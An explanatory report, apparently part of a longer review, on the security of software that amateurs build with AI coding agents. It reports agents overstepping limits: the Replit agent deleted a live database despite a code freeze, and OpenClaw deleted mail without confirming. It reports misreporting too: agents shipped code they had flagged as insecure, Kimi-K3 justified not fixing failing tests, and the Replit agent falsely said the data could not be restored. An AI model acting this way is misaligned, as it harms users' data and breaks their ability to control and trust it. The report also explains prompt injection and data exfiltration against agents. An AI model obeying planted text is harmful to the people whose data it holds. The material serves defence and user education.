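All the requests asked for the same feature, and none indicated which flaw the researchers were looking for, so the phrase about production more than halved the rate without mentioning security. It presumably works because programmers use the phrase for code that must handle unknown users and errors. Its effect was largest for hidden security rules, the most common failure mode in the audit, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16.

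The security skill did about as well. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads when it is relevant, and the one tested is publicly available on GitHub. But forgotten obligations, such as a password check marked in the code's notes as something to add later, recurred in 6 of 21 runs with the skill and in 6 of 21 without it.

Requests to fix an error remained risky under every condition. When the original flaw came from weakening a protection to remove an error, it returned in 13 of 27 baseline runs, 7 of 27 runs with the production phrase, and 7 of 27 runs with the skill.

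The detailed technical prompt did worst, although it looks the most professional. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that the agents followed the details literally and used less of their own judgement. The researchers had also reconstructed the tasks from apps with flaws, so instructions that closely described the original design may have led the agent to repeat the original mistake. Detail can still help, since Farinha's long lists of security requirements made code safer. The result is a reason not to tell an agent how to build something without knowing whether that way is safe.

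### How far 70 flaws can be trusted

The 210 runs per condition cover only 70 different flaws, with three attempts at each. In 78 percent of cases, all three attempts ended the same way, so the runs are not independent. By a rough calculation, the 210 runs are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, which gives the baseline rate of 25.7 percent a margin of error of about nine points in each direction.

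The differences for the production phrase, the skill and the technical prompt are too large to attribute to chance. The two- or three-point differences for polished code and self-checking could easily be due to chance. There is also too little data to tell whether the production phrase is better than the skill, since their results differ by only two runs.

The mix of flaws could also have skewed the results. Hidden security rules made up over half of the flaws in the audit but less than a third of the replayed ones. Weighting each failure mode by its share of the audit changes the results little. The reweighted rates are about 25 percent for the baseline, 8 or 9 percent with the production phrase, and about 42 percent with the technical prompt.

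Two limits are harder to correct. The researchers looked only for the original flaw or one like it, so a run without it may have introduced a different one. They also didn't report whether the new feature worked, so some runs may have avoided the flaw only because the agent failed to build the feature. This second limit is less worrying because the reminder in Wu and colleagues' experiment hardly affected whether code worked.

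A difference of one run out of 210 doesn't show that Sol, the strongest model, is worse than Terra, the middle one, or that the two are equal. Sol could be about ten points better or worse, and this experiment would probably not have detected it. But a gain as large as the one from the production phrase is unlikely. So this experiment gives someone who already uses Terra no reason to expect that paying for Sol will help as much as changing her request.

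The result also can't be generalized to all models, because Terra clearly beat the weaker Luna and all three models belong to one generation from one company. Compagna found that the share of secure solutions rose from 20.1 to 34.1 percent when the newer GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in the same coding agent. Choosing a newer model may therefore help even if choosing the most expensive model of the same generation doesn't.

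Results varied even under identical conditions. In 22 percent of the combinations of flaw and condition, the three attempts included both safe and unsafe code. One safe program is therefore weak evidence that the same request will produce safe code again.

### When the agent names the risk and leaves it in

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. Deng and colleagues read the logs of those 434 runs and found that in 90 of them, or 20.7 percent, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a code comment or a recommendation to fix the problem later.

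Wu and colleagues saw a related pattern when security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model. When Kimi-K3's own tests gave a suspicious result, the model tended to justify not fixing the code, for instance by concluding that the test was too strict.

The 20.7 percent figure covers only risks that the agent wrote down, so the true share could be higher. Nobody counted how often an agent noticed a risk and then dealt with it, so we can't say how reliably noticing leads to a repair. The logs of the other 344 runs contain no acknowledgement of a risk, and acting on warnings more often wouldn't have helped in those runs unless the agent also noticed more.

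A warning can be a reasonable way to leave a decision to a professional, but an amateur may not understand it, and she won't see it if it is a comment in the code. Deng and colleagues recommend that agents be unable to finish a task while a risk they have identified is unresolved. Until agents work that way, the user can ask the agent which risks it noticed and have it fix each one before she uses the program.

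### Which cheap instructions help an amateur

Good evidence supports adding a short request for production-ready code, or for code that is secure and free of vulnerabilities. These experiments didn't test the two together, so their effects may not add up. A security skill works about as well as asking for production-ready code and, once installed, doesn't have to be remembered each time, but a beginner has to find one she can trust.

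Asking for well-structured code or telling the agent to review its changes made no clear difference. The review request didn't say what to look for, so its result doesn't show whether a separate audit with a checklist would help. Copying technical instructions from a tutorial or forum could do harm if the user doesn't understand them.

As with an audit, the maker of the bill tracker can help by adding facts that only she knows. She could write that only she and her partner may see all the bills, that her brother-in-law may see only those for the cottage, and that any email might come from a criminal. These plain-language requirements leave the design to the agent and supply the kind of policy that models missed most often in Wu and colleagues' test, even with a reminder. No experiment described here tested requests written this way by amateurs, but Farinha's results make it likely that they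 would help.

The instructions also need to apply to later requests, particularly repairs. Many coding tools read a file of standing instructions that guides the whole session, as Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies. The user can ask the agent to save her requirements there. Like most defences in the survey, this still relies on the model's judgement, and the agent may ignore the file.

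These findings should apply to private tools to the extent that the tools handle outside material, hold keys or keep data online. The findings don't cover permissions that a person grants outside the code, such as access to a whole mailbox. A better request makes flaws in the code less likely but doesn't rule them out. If building a program gave an agent six separate chances to make a mistake like the ones Deng and colleagues replayed, the chance of at least one flaw would be 83 percent at the baseline rate and about 50 percent with the production phrase.

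## Studies of how people check software they did not write

Even with a better request, someone who makes a private tool has to decide whether to trust the result. Most people who build software with AI look at something, even if the software is called "unreviewed". They click through the screens, read the AI's summary or run the program once. In a survey, "I check the code" can mean any of these.

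### What people say they check

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who make software with AI, recruited through the survey site Prolific. The respondents fell into three equal groups: non-developers with no programming training, novices who had done a course or some small projects, and professionals. The non-developers are fairly typical makers of personal software. Of the non-developers, 56 percent used AI to code for personal projects, and 52 percent made small scripts or automations.

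All three groups generally found the code useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to send the AI another request instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception-action gap", in which people know that the code may be bad but can't do much about it.

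It is unclear from the survey answers how people checked the code. In every group, the typical respondent denied running AI code without checking it first, but also agreed that they usually run it once to see if it works. A professional can read the code before running it, but it is hard to see what a non-developer could check before the first run, except by asking the AI. Another question was about whether people carefully "test or review" the code, which combines the two activities that are most important to distinguish. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, and the survey had no question specifically about security.

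Practice at coding without AI seems to matter more than job title. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI for coding and how many hours a week they coded without it, being a professional no longer predicted checking. Each step up the scale of hours spent coding without AI was associated with about 15 percent higher odds of checking more often, so five steps would roughly double the odds. The practice may not be the cause, since careful people may prefer to write some code themselves. But if practice does teach people to check, the 46 percent of the study's non-developers who never code without AI do not get it.

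### What checking looks like on video

In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 YouTube videos. Seven were recordings of people building software with AI, totalling about 16 hours and 254 requests. Three of the seven people never read any code.

One of the three didn't open any files in nearly five hours of recording. Over about an hour, this person sent Claude Code 31 messages in a row that contained only error messages. They also switched on a mode that let the agent run commands without asking permission. This person recognized the problem, complaining about getting the same errors again and saying they envied senior developers, who would know what the errors meant.

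The people who could read code checked quite differently. One inspected the results of 28 of their 54 requests. Another asked the AI to write automatic tests and, when they all passed, suspected that they would pass whatever the program did. This person then printed the values the program was using, thought up more unusual cases with the AI's help, and found a bug. A beginner who saw the same tests pass would have had no reason to doubt them.

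Someone who doesn't read code can judge it only by what appears on the screen and what the AI replies. The sender of the 31 messages sensibly asked the AI whether an error was important and needed fixing, but the same AI had written the code.

Seven recordings are too few to show how common this behavior is, and some of the carelessness was performed for the audience. One person announced that they would accept everything "without even reading" because that was the point of vibe coding. Experienced developers seem to be more careful at work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that the developers observed avoided pure vibe coding.

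### Whether AI makes people overconfident

In the best-known experiment on this question, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks in which it was easy to make a security mistake. One task was to open a file only if it was in a permitted folder, and another was to add a record to a database. The researchers gave 33 participants an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

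On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who gave the assistant more detail, such as the task's instructions and the functions it should use, got safer code.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. They analysed code from 58 students they had asked to write the functions of a shopping-list program in C, a language in which it is easy to mishandle memory. The group with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10 percent higher than the group without one. In the assisted group, 63 percent of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves, and 36 percent were in suggestions they accepted from the AI.

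Differences between the two studies could explain their different results. Handling memory in C takes care at every line, and students make many memory errors without AI help. Encrypting a message safely depends more on knowing a rule, and a student who doesn't know the rule can't tell that a suggestion breaks it. Perry and colleagues also saw mixed effects on their own C task. Sandoval's students had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests, while Perry's participants had two hours. Chance may account for some of the remaining difference, because Perry's comparison group had only 14 people.

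Neither result is strong evidence about the security of code that AI writes today. The assistants of 2022 supplied short pieces of code, which people read and then accepted or rejected one at a time. Agents now write the whole program, and their scores on the SusVibes security test rose a good deal during 2026.

A newer experiment only partly supports the finding about confidence, which could have held up longer because it is about people. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote two pieces of security code, with or without GitHub Copilot. One task used OAuth, the standard behind consent screens like the one the bill tracker's maker clicked through. Participants knew that the researchers would judge their code's security. None of the solutions was fully secure, yet most participants were confident in theirs. On the OAuth task, five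 people without Copilot and two with it recognised that their code was insecure, as did three and one on the other task.

Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments. The numbers were lower with Copilot, as Perry and colleagues would predict, but they are far too small to confirm the prediction. So there is good evidence that people overrate the security of their code, but only weak evidence that AI makes this worse. The first finding alone is a concern for people who make private tools, because most of these participants misjudged their code's security even though they could read the code and had been told to think about security.

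### Knowledge that helps without reading code

Programming knowledge may also help people who never see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students in Zurich build or extend small apps, such as a meal planner, by typing requests to Claude Sonnet 4 without seeing any of the code. The researchers graded how well each app worked and compared the grades with the students' scores on tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning.

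Students' computer science scores correlated with the quality of their apps at 0.39, and their writing scores at 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together, the two scores explained about a fifth of the differences in quality. After the researchers allowed for general reasoning, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing was no longer statistically significant. More frequent AI users did slightly worse, so experience with chatbots doesn't explain the result. More likely, people who have studied programming know which details they need to specify.

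All the students had taken an introductory computer science course, so the experiment can't show how complete beginners would do. The grades covered only the apps' visible behavior, so an app with a perfect score could still have had security holes.

In the pilot study, the researchers gave students a finished sample app to copy, and some students overlooked features in it even though they were free to try everything. For the main study, the researchers added a notice listing the features a student hadn't tried yet, and nearly everyone then found them all. Someone making her own bill tracker has no correct version to compare it with and no list of what she hasn't tested.

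### Programs that run and calculate wrongly

A private tool that gives wrong answers can do harm even without an attacker. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, measured how often small calculators for building-site safety give wrong answers. Uddin had an AI write 150 requests in the voices of a safety manager, a foreman and a construction worker. In one, the foreman wants a phone tool to tell him whether scaffold planks will break under two men. Three models each wrote a Python script for every request, 450 in all. Uddin ran them all and had another AI judge whether their logic followed US workplace safety rules.

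Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran without an error (85.3 percent). Of those 384, 174 had the safety logic wrong (45.3 percent).

| Model | Scripts that ran, out of 150 | Ran with wrong logic | Share of running scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 80 | 56.3% |

Seeing a script run was therefore little help in judging whether it was correct. About 47 percent of all the scripts ran and had correct logic. Among only the scripts that ran, the share with correct logic was 55 percent. GPT-4o-mini's scripts crashed least often, but the ones that ran were wrong most often.

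The script for the scaffold planks added the weights of two workers, 360 pounds in total, compared that with a plank strength of 500 pounds, and reported that the planks were safe. The rules require a plank to hold four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds here. The script's arithmetic was correct, but the script left out this safety factor, and the foreman could not have seen from the screen that it was missing.

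Another script gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The model was asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. It made up a strength of 500 newtons for the rail and a weight of 70 kilograms for the worker, and the script reported that the rail was too weak. That was correct, because the rules require 890 newtons, but the script never compared the rail with that requirement. It would have approved the same rail for anyone weighing about 51 kilograms or less. The 45.3 percent is therefore the share of scripts that ran but had faulty logic, not all of which displayed a wrong answer when Uddin ran them.

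This rate doesn't apply to the tools people make now. The three models were small and are well out of date, and nobody could ask them for corrections. The instructions also told the models to make up any missing values, because the scripts had to run unattended. The AI judge relied on its own knowledge of the rules. Two software developers agreed closely with its verdicts on a sample of 90 scripts, but neither was a safety specialist. There is no better figure for personal tools in use. Siddeeq and colleagues rated the evidence on short-term quality and defects in vibe-coded software as weak. They found 146 sources directly about vibe coding, of which only 58 were empirical studies or evaluations of tools.

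The comparison between voices is more useful because all the requests came with the same instructions. Scripts relied on made-up values in 87 percent of cases when the request was in the worker's voice and in 65 percent when it was in the safety manager's. Uddin had designed the worker's requests to leave things out, so this mostly confirms that gaps in a request lead to guesses in the program. Similarly, if the bill tracker's maker doesn't say what to do with a bill that has no due date, the program may assume 30 days and list a date that the company never set.

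### Why visible faults get fixed and silent ones stay

Suppose the first version of the bill tracker has two faults. It stops with an error whenever an email has an attachment, and it reads dates with the day first, so it takes an insurer's "5/6" as June 5 when the insurer means May 6. It reads dates like "5/20" correctly because there is no twentieth month, so the program reads the month first instead.

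The attachment fault doesn't last long. The list stays empty, an error message appears, and the maker pastes it into her conversation with the agent. She repeats this until the message is gone, then stops, although the date fault is still there. This kind of debugging removes the faults she can see, so the faults that remain are mostly ones she can't. Using the program for a month makes her trust it more, although she learns nothing about the dates until the insurer charges a late fee.

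Some repairs make a fault harder to notice without removing it. In the recordings that Chou and colleagues studied, the person who sent the 31 error messages also ran into a race condition, in which two operations use the same data at once and the result depends on which finishes first. The usual fix is a lock that makes one operation wait for the other, but this person suggested adding delays before the program writes to its database. Delays make the operations less likely to overlap, so the error appears less often, but it can still damage the data when it occurs.

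Error handling can have the same effect. In one of the apps that Deng and colleagues audited, it hid a failure of the encryption, and a crash would have been safer for the users. A program that explains what went wrong is still better than one that crashes, and Uddin counts it as a weakness that only 16 percent of the scripts had any error handling.

To find a silent fault, the owner needs a separate source for the right answer, which software testers call an oracle. The maker of the bill tracker has a good oracle in her old bills. Without reading any code, she can run the program on last year's email and compare 20 due dates, including some early in the month, with the bills themselves. She has no such oracle for security, because her list looks exactly as she expects even if the database has no access rules.

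### What spreadsheets show

Spreadsheets are the longest record of unreviewed programs that people write for themselves. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) compares vibe coding with the arrival of the personal computer, when people began to make spreadsheets for family budgets and databases for small businesses. Those people knew their problems well, as the makers of AI-written tools do now, but they still made many mistakes.

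Raymond Panko, an information systems researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected research on spreadsheet errors for many years. In the field audits he gathered from the mid-1990s onwards, inspectors found errors in nearly nine out of ten workbooks. When researchers counted by cell, they typically found errors in a few percent of cells, and the rates were similar in experiments where people built a spreadsheet from a written problem. In one of Panko's own experiments, people who checked a spreadsheet alone found roughly six in ten of the planted errors, and groups of three found about eight in ten.

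A low rate per cell leads to a high rate per workbook because a workbook has many formulas. If each of *n* formulas has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a spreadsheet has 100 formulas and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 63 percent. If one person checks it and finds 60 percent of errors, the chance that an error remains falls to 33 percent. If a group checks it and finds 80 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent. Some errors don't matter, because they change a total by a few cents or affect a forecast that nobody uses.

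The comparison between spreadsheets and AI-written tools is strongest for errors that produce wrong results. A spreadsheet with a bad formula shows a neat number, as a faulty AI-written tool does, and its author sees no reason to doubt the number. The inspection results are also a reason not to rely on a single check, even by a competent person.

The spreadsheet error rates don't carry over to software written by AI. Many spreadsheet errors are human slips, such as a sum that misses the last row, while the script for the scaffold planks added correctly but left out a rule. A line of code also isn't equivalent to a cell. Spreadsheets are easier for their owners to check, too, because the intermediate results are visible and clicking a cell shows its formula. The bill tracker displays a finished list, and the steps that produced it are in files its maker has never opened.

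The comparison with spreadsheets is weakest for security. A spreadsheet rarely holds a credential or accepts connections from the internet, and an ordinary one does nothing until somebody opens it. A wrong total in a household budget has no effect until a person acts on it. The bill tracker has a token for the whole mailbox and a database with a public address, and it runs every night with nobody watching. Decades of mostly harmless family spreadsheets are therefore no evidence that tools like this are harmless.

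### When to ask a second person

This problem is more serious for doctors who build their own software, because a wrong result can injure a patient. Ong and colleagues, who are mostly eye specialists and early users of vibe coding, propose rules that get stricter as a tool's use gets riskier. For a personal tool that uses no patient data and does not affect clinical decisions, they think the maker's own testing and judgement are enough, as long as she keeps notes on the requests she made and how the tool works. If a team uses a tool for administrative work such as scheduling, they say a second person should review its logic, a named person should be responsible for maintaining it, and the hospital's IT or data protection staff should know about it. They advise against using vibe coding alone, without technical expertise, for anything whose failure could harm a patient.

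This advice is based on experience, without a test of whether it prevents harm. But it sensibly excludes tools with patient data from the lowest tier, even if one doctor is the only user.

A household has no IT department, but the second person who checks the software doesn't always have to be a programmer. The partner of the bill tracker's maker could compare the list with the bills as well as anyone. He knows when the insurer's payment usually goes out, so he might notice that its date is wrong. He couldn't tell whether the database has access rules, so she would need somebody who can test it from outside, or at least an automated audit. One of the people in the videos that Chou and colleagues analysed asked professional developers to look for security problems.

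## Permissions and credentials given to agents and automations

The maker of the bill tracker gave access to both the coding agent and the finished program. While she was building the tracker, the agent could run commands, install packages and open files on her computer, usually with all the rights of her own user account. It could do more damage in an hour than the program can, but its access normally ended with the session, and she was at the screen while it worked. The finished program has only a token for her mailbox and a key to the database, but it uses them unsupervised every night and can continue until somebody revokes them.

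A coding agent chooses each step as it goes, so nobody can list its actions in advance, whereas a bill tracker made of ordinary code does the same few things every night. But if the tracker uses a language model to decide what to do, or if its maker instead lets a personal agent such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots handle her mail directly, a system that chooses its own actions has lasting access to her accounts. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), would love that kind of help but doesn't trust these products with his email or bank details. He worries that someone could take advantage of an agent or that it could go beyond its instructions, and the incidents below include examples of both.

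### When a mistake becomes an action

Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, according to what an AI may do without permission and what a person still approves.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person approves | What a mistake can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line being written |
| L1, guided generation | Writes pieces of code on request | Whether to copy each piece | The copied piece |
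| L2, multi-file editing | Proposes changes across a project | Each set of changes | The project's files |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands, installs packages, uses other services | Single commands or risky steps | The computer and connected services |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, builds, tests and submits the work | The finished result | Shared systems and live apps |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts tasks by itself | The rules it works under, and exceptions | Anything the rules allow |

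Below L3, a bad line of code does nothing until a person accepts and runs it. At L3, the agent runs commands itself, so a wrong deletion command removes files immediately. At L4, the person sees only the result, and by then a flaw may already be in a live app. The same product can work at different levels depending on its settings. One person in the recordings that Chou and colleagues studied switched off all permission requests, which moved the agent from L3 to L4.

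For someone who can't read code, the lower levels offer much less protection than the table suggests. L2 relies on a person reading the changes, and L3 relies on a person judging each command. The maker of the bill tracker has little basis for deciding which requests to refuse, so in practice she is close to L4 whatever her settings are. None of the surveys or recordings described earlier measured how often people approve such requests without understanding them.

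### How an email can give instructions to a program

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI reads, and the AI treats that text as an instruction. Jha and colleagues trace this to how language models receive input. The user's request, files, web pages and the results of earlier steps all go into one long text, called the context window, and nothing enforces a separation between instructions and other material.

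Whether a hostile email can affect the bill tracker this way depends on how the tracker recognises bills. If ordinary code searches for amounts and dates, no model reads the message and there is nothing to persuade. But bills come in many layouts, so the coding agent may well have written a tracker that sends each message to a language model. An attack on that version would go as follows:

1. A stranger sends the household an email that looks like a bill and also contains a sentence meant for the AI.
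2. At two o'clock the tracker fetches it with the day's other messages.
3. The tracker adds the message to its own instructions and sends both to the model.
4. The model may follow the stranger's sentence as if it came from the tracker's owner.
5. The damage depends on what the tracker allows the model to do next.

Hostile text in an email can also reach an AI agent when the household's bill tracker contains no AI. If a bill is missing from the list, the owner may ask her coding agent why, and the agent may open the email to find out. The hostile text is then in the context window of an agent that can run commands on her computer.

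In 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that makes prompt injection most dangerous: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An AI with all three can be tricked into sending private data to a stranger. Removing any one of them prevents that kind of theft, although an injected instruction could still delete or change something. A tracker that uses a model to read a mailbox already has the first two. It could send data out by email, if it has permission, or by opening a web address, if the model can choose any address, because the request can carry data. A read-only mail token therefore prevents the tracker from sending email but doesn't stop it from leaking data through web requests.

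A program that uses a model to list bills from a user's email can be useful without giving the model a way to send data out. The program could pass the model one message at a time and accept only a payee, an amount and a due date in return. Ordinary code could then check that the amount is a number and the date is valid. A successful prompt injection could still add a false bill to the list, but it couldn't search the mailbox or send anything to the attacker. If the program also paid bills, however, it could pay the false one.

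Researchers have shown that such attacks work on current products. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports two demonstrations from the same week in August. One team got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal a password from a user's inbox. Another got Grok to reveal users' chats and other personal information, and that attack still worked when the article was published, although xAI had known about it since June.

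Some defences train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and others try to detect planted text. Jha and colleagues note that both depend on a judgement that will sometimes be wrong, and they cite an analysis arguing that published success rates are too optimistic because the tests used simple attacks. Isolation, as in the tracker that accepts only three fields, limits what a deceived model can do. Researchers have tested isolation mainly on general tasks and much less on programming, where the material is full of legitimate instructions, such as how to install a package. This gap is serious for coding agents but matters less for a program that reads bills.

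### Grok Build's uploads of whole projects

*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a researcher recorded what Grok Build, the command-line coding agent of xAI (also called SpaceXAI), sent over the internet. The researcher planted a file with a unique marker in a project and told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build uploaded the entire project anyway, including its saved change history. The researcher rebuilt the project from the intercepted upload and found the marker. A test on a second project had the same result. This case is separate from the apps built with Grok that Claroc found open to strangers.

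The program uploaded the files without any decision by the language model. In a test with about 12 gigabytes of random files, the conversation with the model came to 192 kilobytes, while more than 5 gigabytes left the computer through a separate channel before the researcher stopped the recording. The uploads continued after the account had used up its free allowance of model replies. The program contained code to split large projects into pieces and send them to a storage area set aside for this purpose. The upload was therefore a design choice by the company, not a mistake by the AI or an attack.

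Grok's coding agent could send passwords off the computer in two ways. It uploaded the whole project, including any passwords saved in tracked files or their history, and when it opened a settings file containing passwords, it sent them to xAI unaltered. Turning off Grok's "Improve the model" option did not prevent either, because that setting governs training. Other cloud-based agents also send the files they read to their makers' servers, but Claude Code and Codex did not upload whole projects when cereblab compared the tools.

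The best-known claim about the incident comes from one user, quoted by Willison, who ran the tool in their home folder and reported that it uploaded "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". SSH keys are credentials for logging in to other computers. This claim has less evidence behind it, because the tests by cereblab covered only projects under version control and don't show what the tool did with an ordinary folder. If the account is right, it should worry beginners most, because a terminal window usually opens in the home folder and they may well start the agent there.

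The Hacker News (2026) reports that the uploads stopped on July 13 after the company changed a setting on its servers, without an update to the tool. The company said that it never stored code from business customers with a zero-retention agreement, and that other users could type a command to switch off retention and delete their data. According to cereblab, that command affects what the company keeps but does not stop the tool from sending data. Elon Musk promised that all data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". On July 15 the company published the tool's source code and said it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads. That is hard to reconcile with cereblab's tests, in which the researcher found no setting that disabled uploads but did not try every kind of account.

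According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had advertised that the tool transmitted nothing from the user's codebase during a session. Musk later said that keeping some data helps with debugging. Gergely replies in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that the history and password files don't help with debugging, and that an agent can index a project without storing a copy on a server. There is no proof that the company trained models on the data or that its staff read it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* says outsiders don't know how many users were affected or how anyone could verify the deletion.

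Anyone who used the tool during this period should replace every key it could have sent, including keys that had been removed from the code but remained in its history. A household might not know which keys the tool could have sent.

### The deleted Replit database

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app for its members with Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent also falsely told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by hand.

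The agent ran commands it had been told not to run, without anyone attacking the app. It could do so only because Replit used one database for both an app's testing and its live data, and let the agent change it at any time. Lemkin hadn't realised this. The agent later wrote that it had panicked (Fortune, 2025). A model produces such explanations afterwards, when asked, so they are weak evidence of why it ran the commands.

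Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and live data, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin thought these were good steps but noted that they still didn't enforce a code freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can only view a read-only copy. Changes to the development database's structure still reach the live one when the owner publishes, but Replit first flags any that could remove data, and the owner must approve them.

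Some older Replit apps kept a shared database for much longer. When someone copied an app under the old system, the copy connected to the original's database, so a change made in one app could affect the other. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 2026.

### OpenClaw and instructions that disappear

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that runs on the user's computer and can manage email, calendars and other accounts. It became very popular in January 2026. The next month Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected it to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her mail. She said she could not stop it from her phone and ran to her computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

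Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it followed her instruction to ask first. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the context window. Like many agents in long sessions, OpenClaw then replaced the earlier text with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also removed the instructions to be proactive that she could find, but couldn't rule out having missed one. Reports differ on the damage. The title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* refers only to an attempt to delete her emails, while Windows Central reports that a large part of the inbox was gone.

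She called it a "rookie mistake", but a careful person would also test on a small example first. The test was misleading because the rule existed only as text in the conversation, and the test was too short for that text to be lost. Lemkin's eleven warnings also existed only as text in the conversation. In both cases, the agent still had permission to delete, so the owner was protected only as long as the model followed the written instructions.

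MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated four other OpenClaw cases from late January and early February. Security researchers found or demonstrated all four, so the cases show what an attacker could do rather than what criminals did.

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open on the internet. The configuration files behind them contained credentials for other services, and anyone could give the agent orders through its chat window.
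- Another researcher found a bug, since listed as CVE-2026-25253, through which a single click on a prepared link could give an attacker control of the computer. The attacker could also switch off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation.
- The security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant instructions that OpenClaw then carried into later sessions. MITRE explains that the agent stored text from web pages and text from its owner in the same memory, without marking which was which.
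- The remaining demonstration used a malicious add-on, a danger that belongs with the software supply chain.

OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted person per installation. Even in a household that seems to meet this condition, anyone who can email the household can send text that the agent may read. The guidance on prompt injection therefore treats incoming mail as untrusted, even when it arrives through the user's own account, and recommends giving the agent few tools and running it in a sandbox.

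The agent's creator has also corrected exaggerated reports. When another bug became public, he wrote in the discussion *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability* that it did not let any random message take over every installation, because an attacker already needed access to the system. An earlier repair had caused the bug by adding a permission check to one route but not to another. The unchecked route allowed the action if information about the user's rights was missing. Deng and colleagues found the same kind of incomplete change in deployed apps.

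### Leaked credentials in AI-assisted code

Incidents show how credentials can leak but not how often. The largest count is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company searches public code on GitHub for credentials, which it calls secrets, and sells tools for finding them. In 2025 it counted 28.65 million new credentials, 34 percent more than the year before. Public commits grew by about 43 percent, so leaks per commit fell by about 6 percent, and the record total came from people publishing more code.

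GitGuardian also found that 3.2 percent of 2025 commits crediting Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, against 1.5 percent of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and by December had fallen to 13, the same as for humans. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The timing fits, but the fall may also reflect changes in who used Claude Code and for which projects, as its monthly commits grew from 22 in January to over two million in December.

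The yearly average of 3.2 percent can't be right if the monthly figures are, because the worst month, August, was 3.1 percent. December had more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits, so even if every other month had been as bad as August, the yearly average would be about 2.6 percent. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference.

Several other things could account for part of the gap between Claude Code and everyone else:

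- From April onwards, Claude Code's commits were on average about twice as long, so each had more room for a secret. Per line of code, the difference may have been small for much of the year.
- GitGuardian recognises AI help by a credit line in the commit, which users can remove. Some of the code counted as human must have been written by AI.
- People who use an agent may be less experienced, or may build more programs that connect to outside services and so need more keys.

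GitGuardian writes that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because a person decides what to publish. A beginner does make that decision, but she may not know that the files contain a key. The comparison supports only the conclusion that AI-assisted code leaked more secrets per commit in mid-2025 and no longer did by the end of the year.

Setup instructions also lead people to put keys in the wrong place. Many agents connect to other services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and users following popular guides write the key directly into a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked. In early 2026 it also found more than 180 secrets in OpenClaw workspaces that their owners had made public.

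None of these counts include private tools that never leave a laptop. A key in such a tool's code does no harm until somebody copies the folder, such as by publishing it, sending it to a friend or running a tool that uploads it. People seem to be less careful with code they expect to stay private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of companies' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones, although this may be because the internal ones are larger and connect to more systems.

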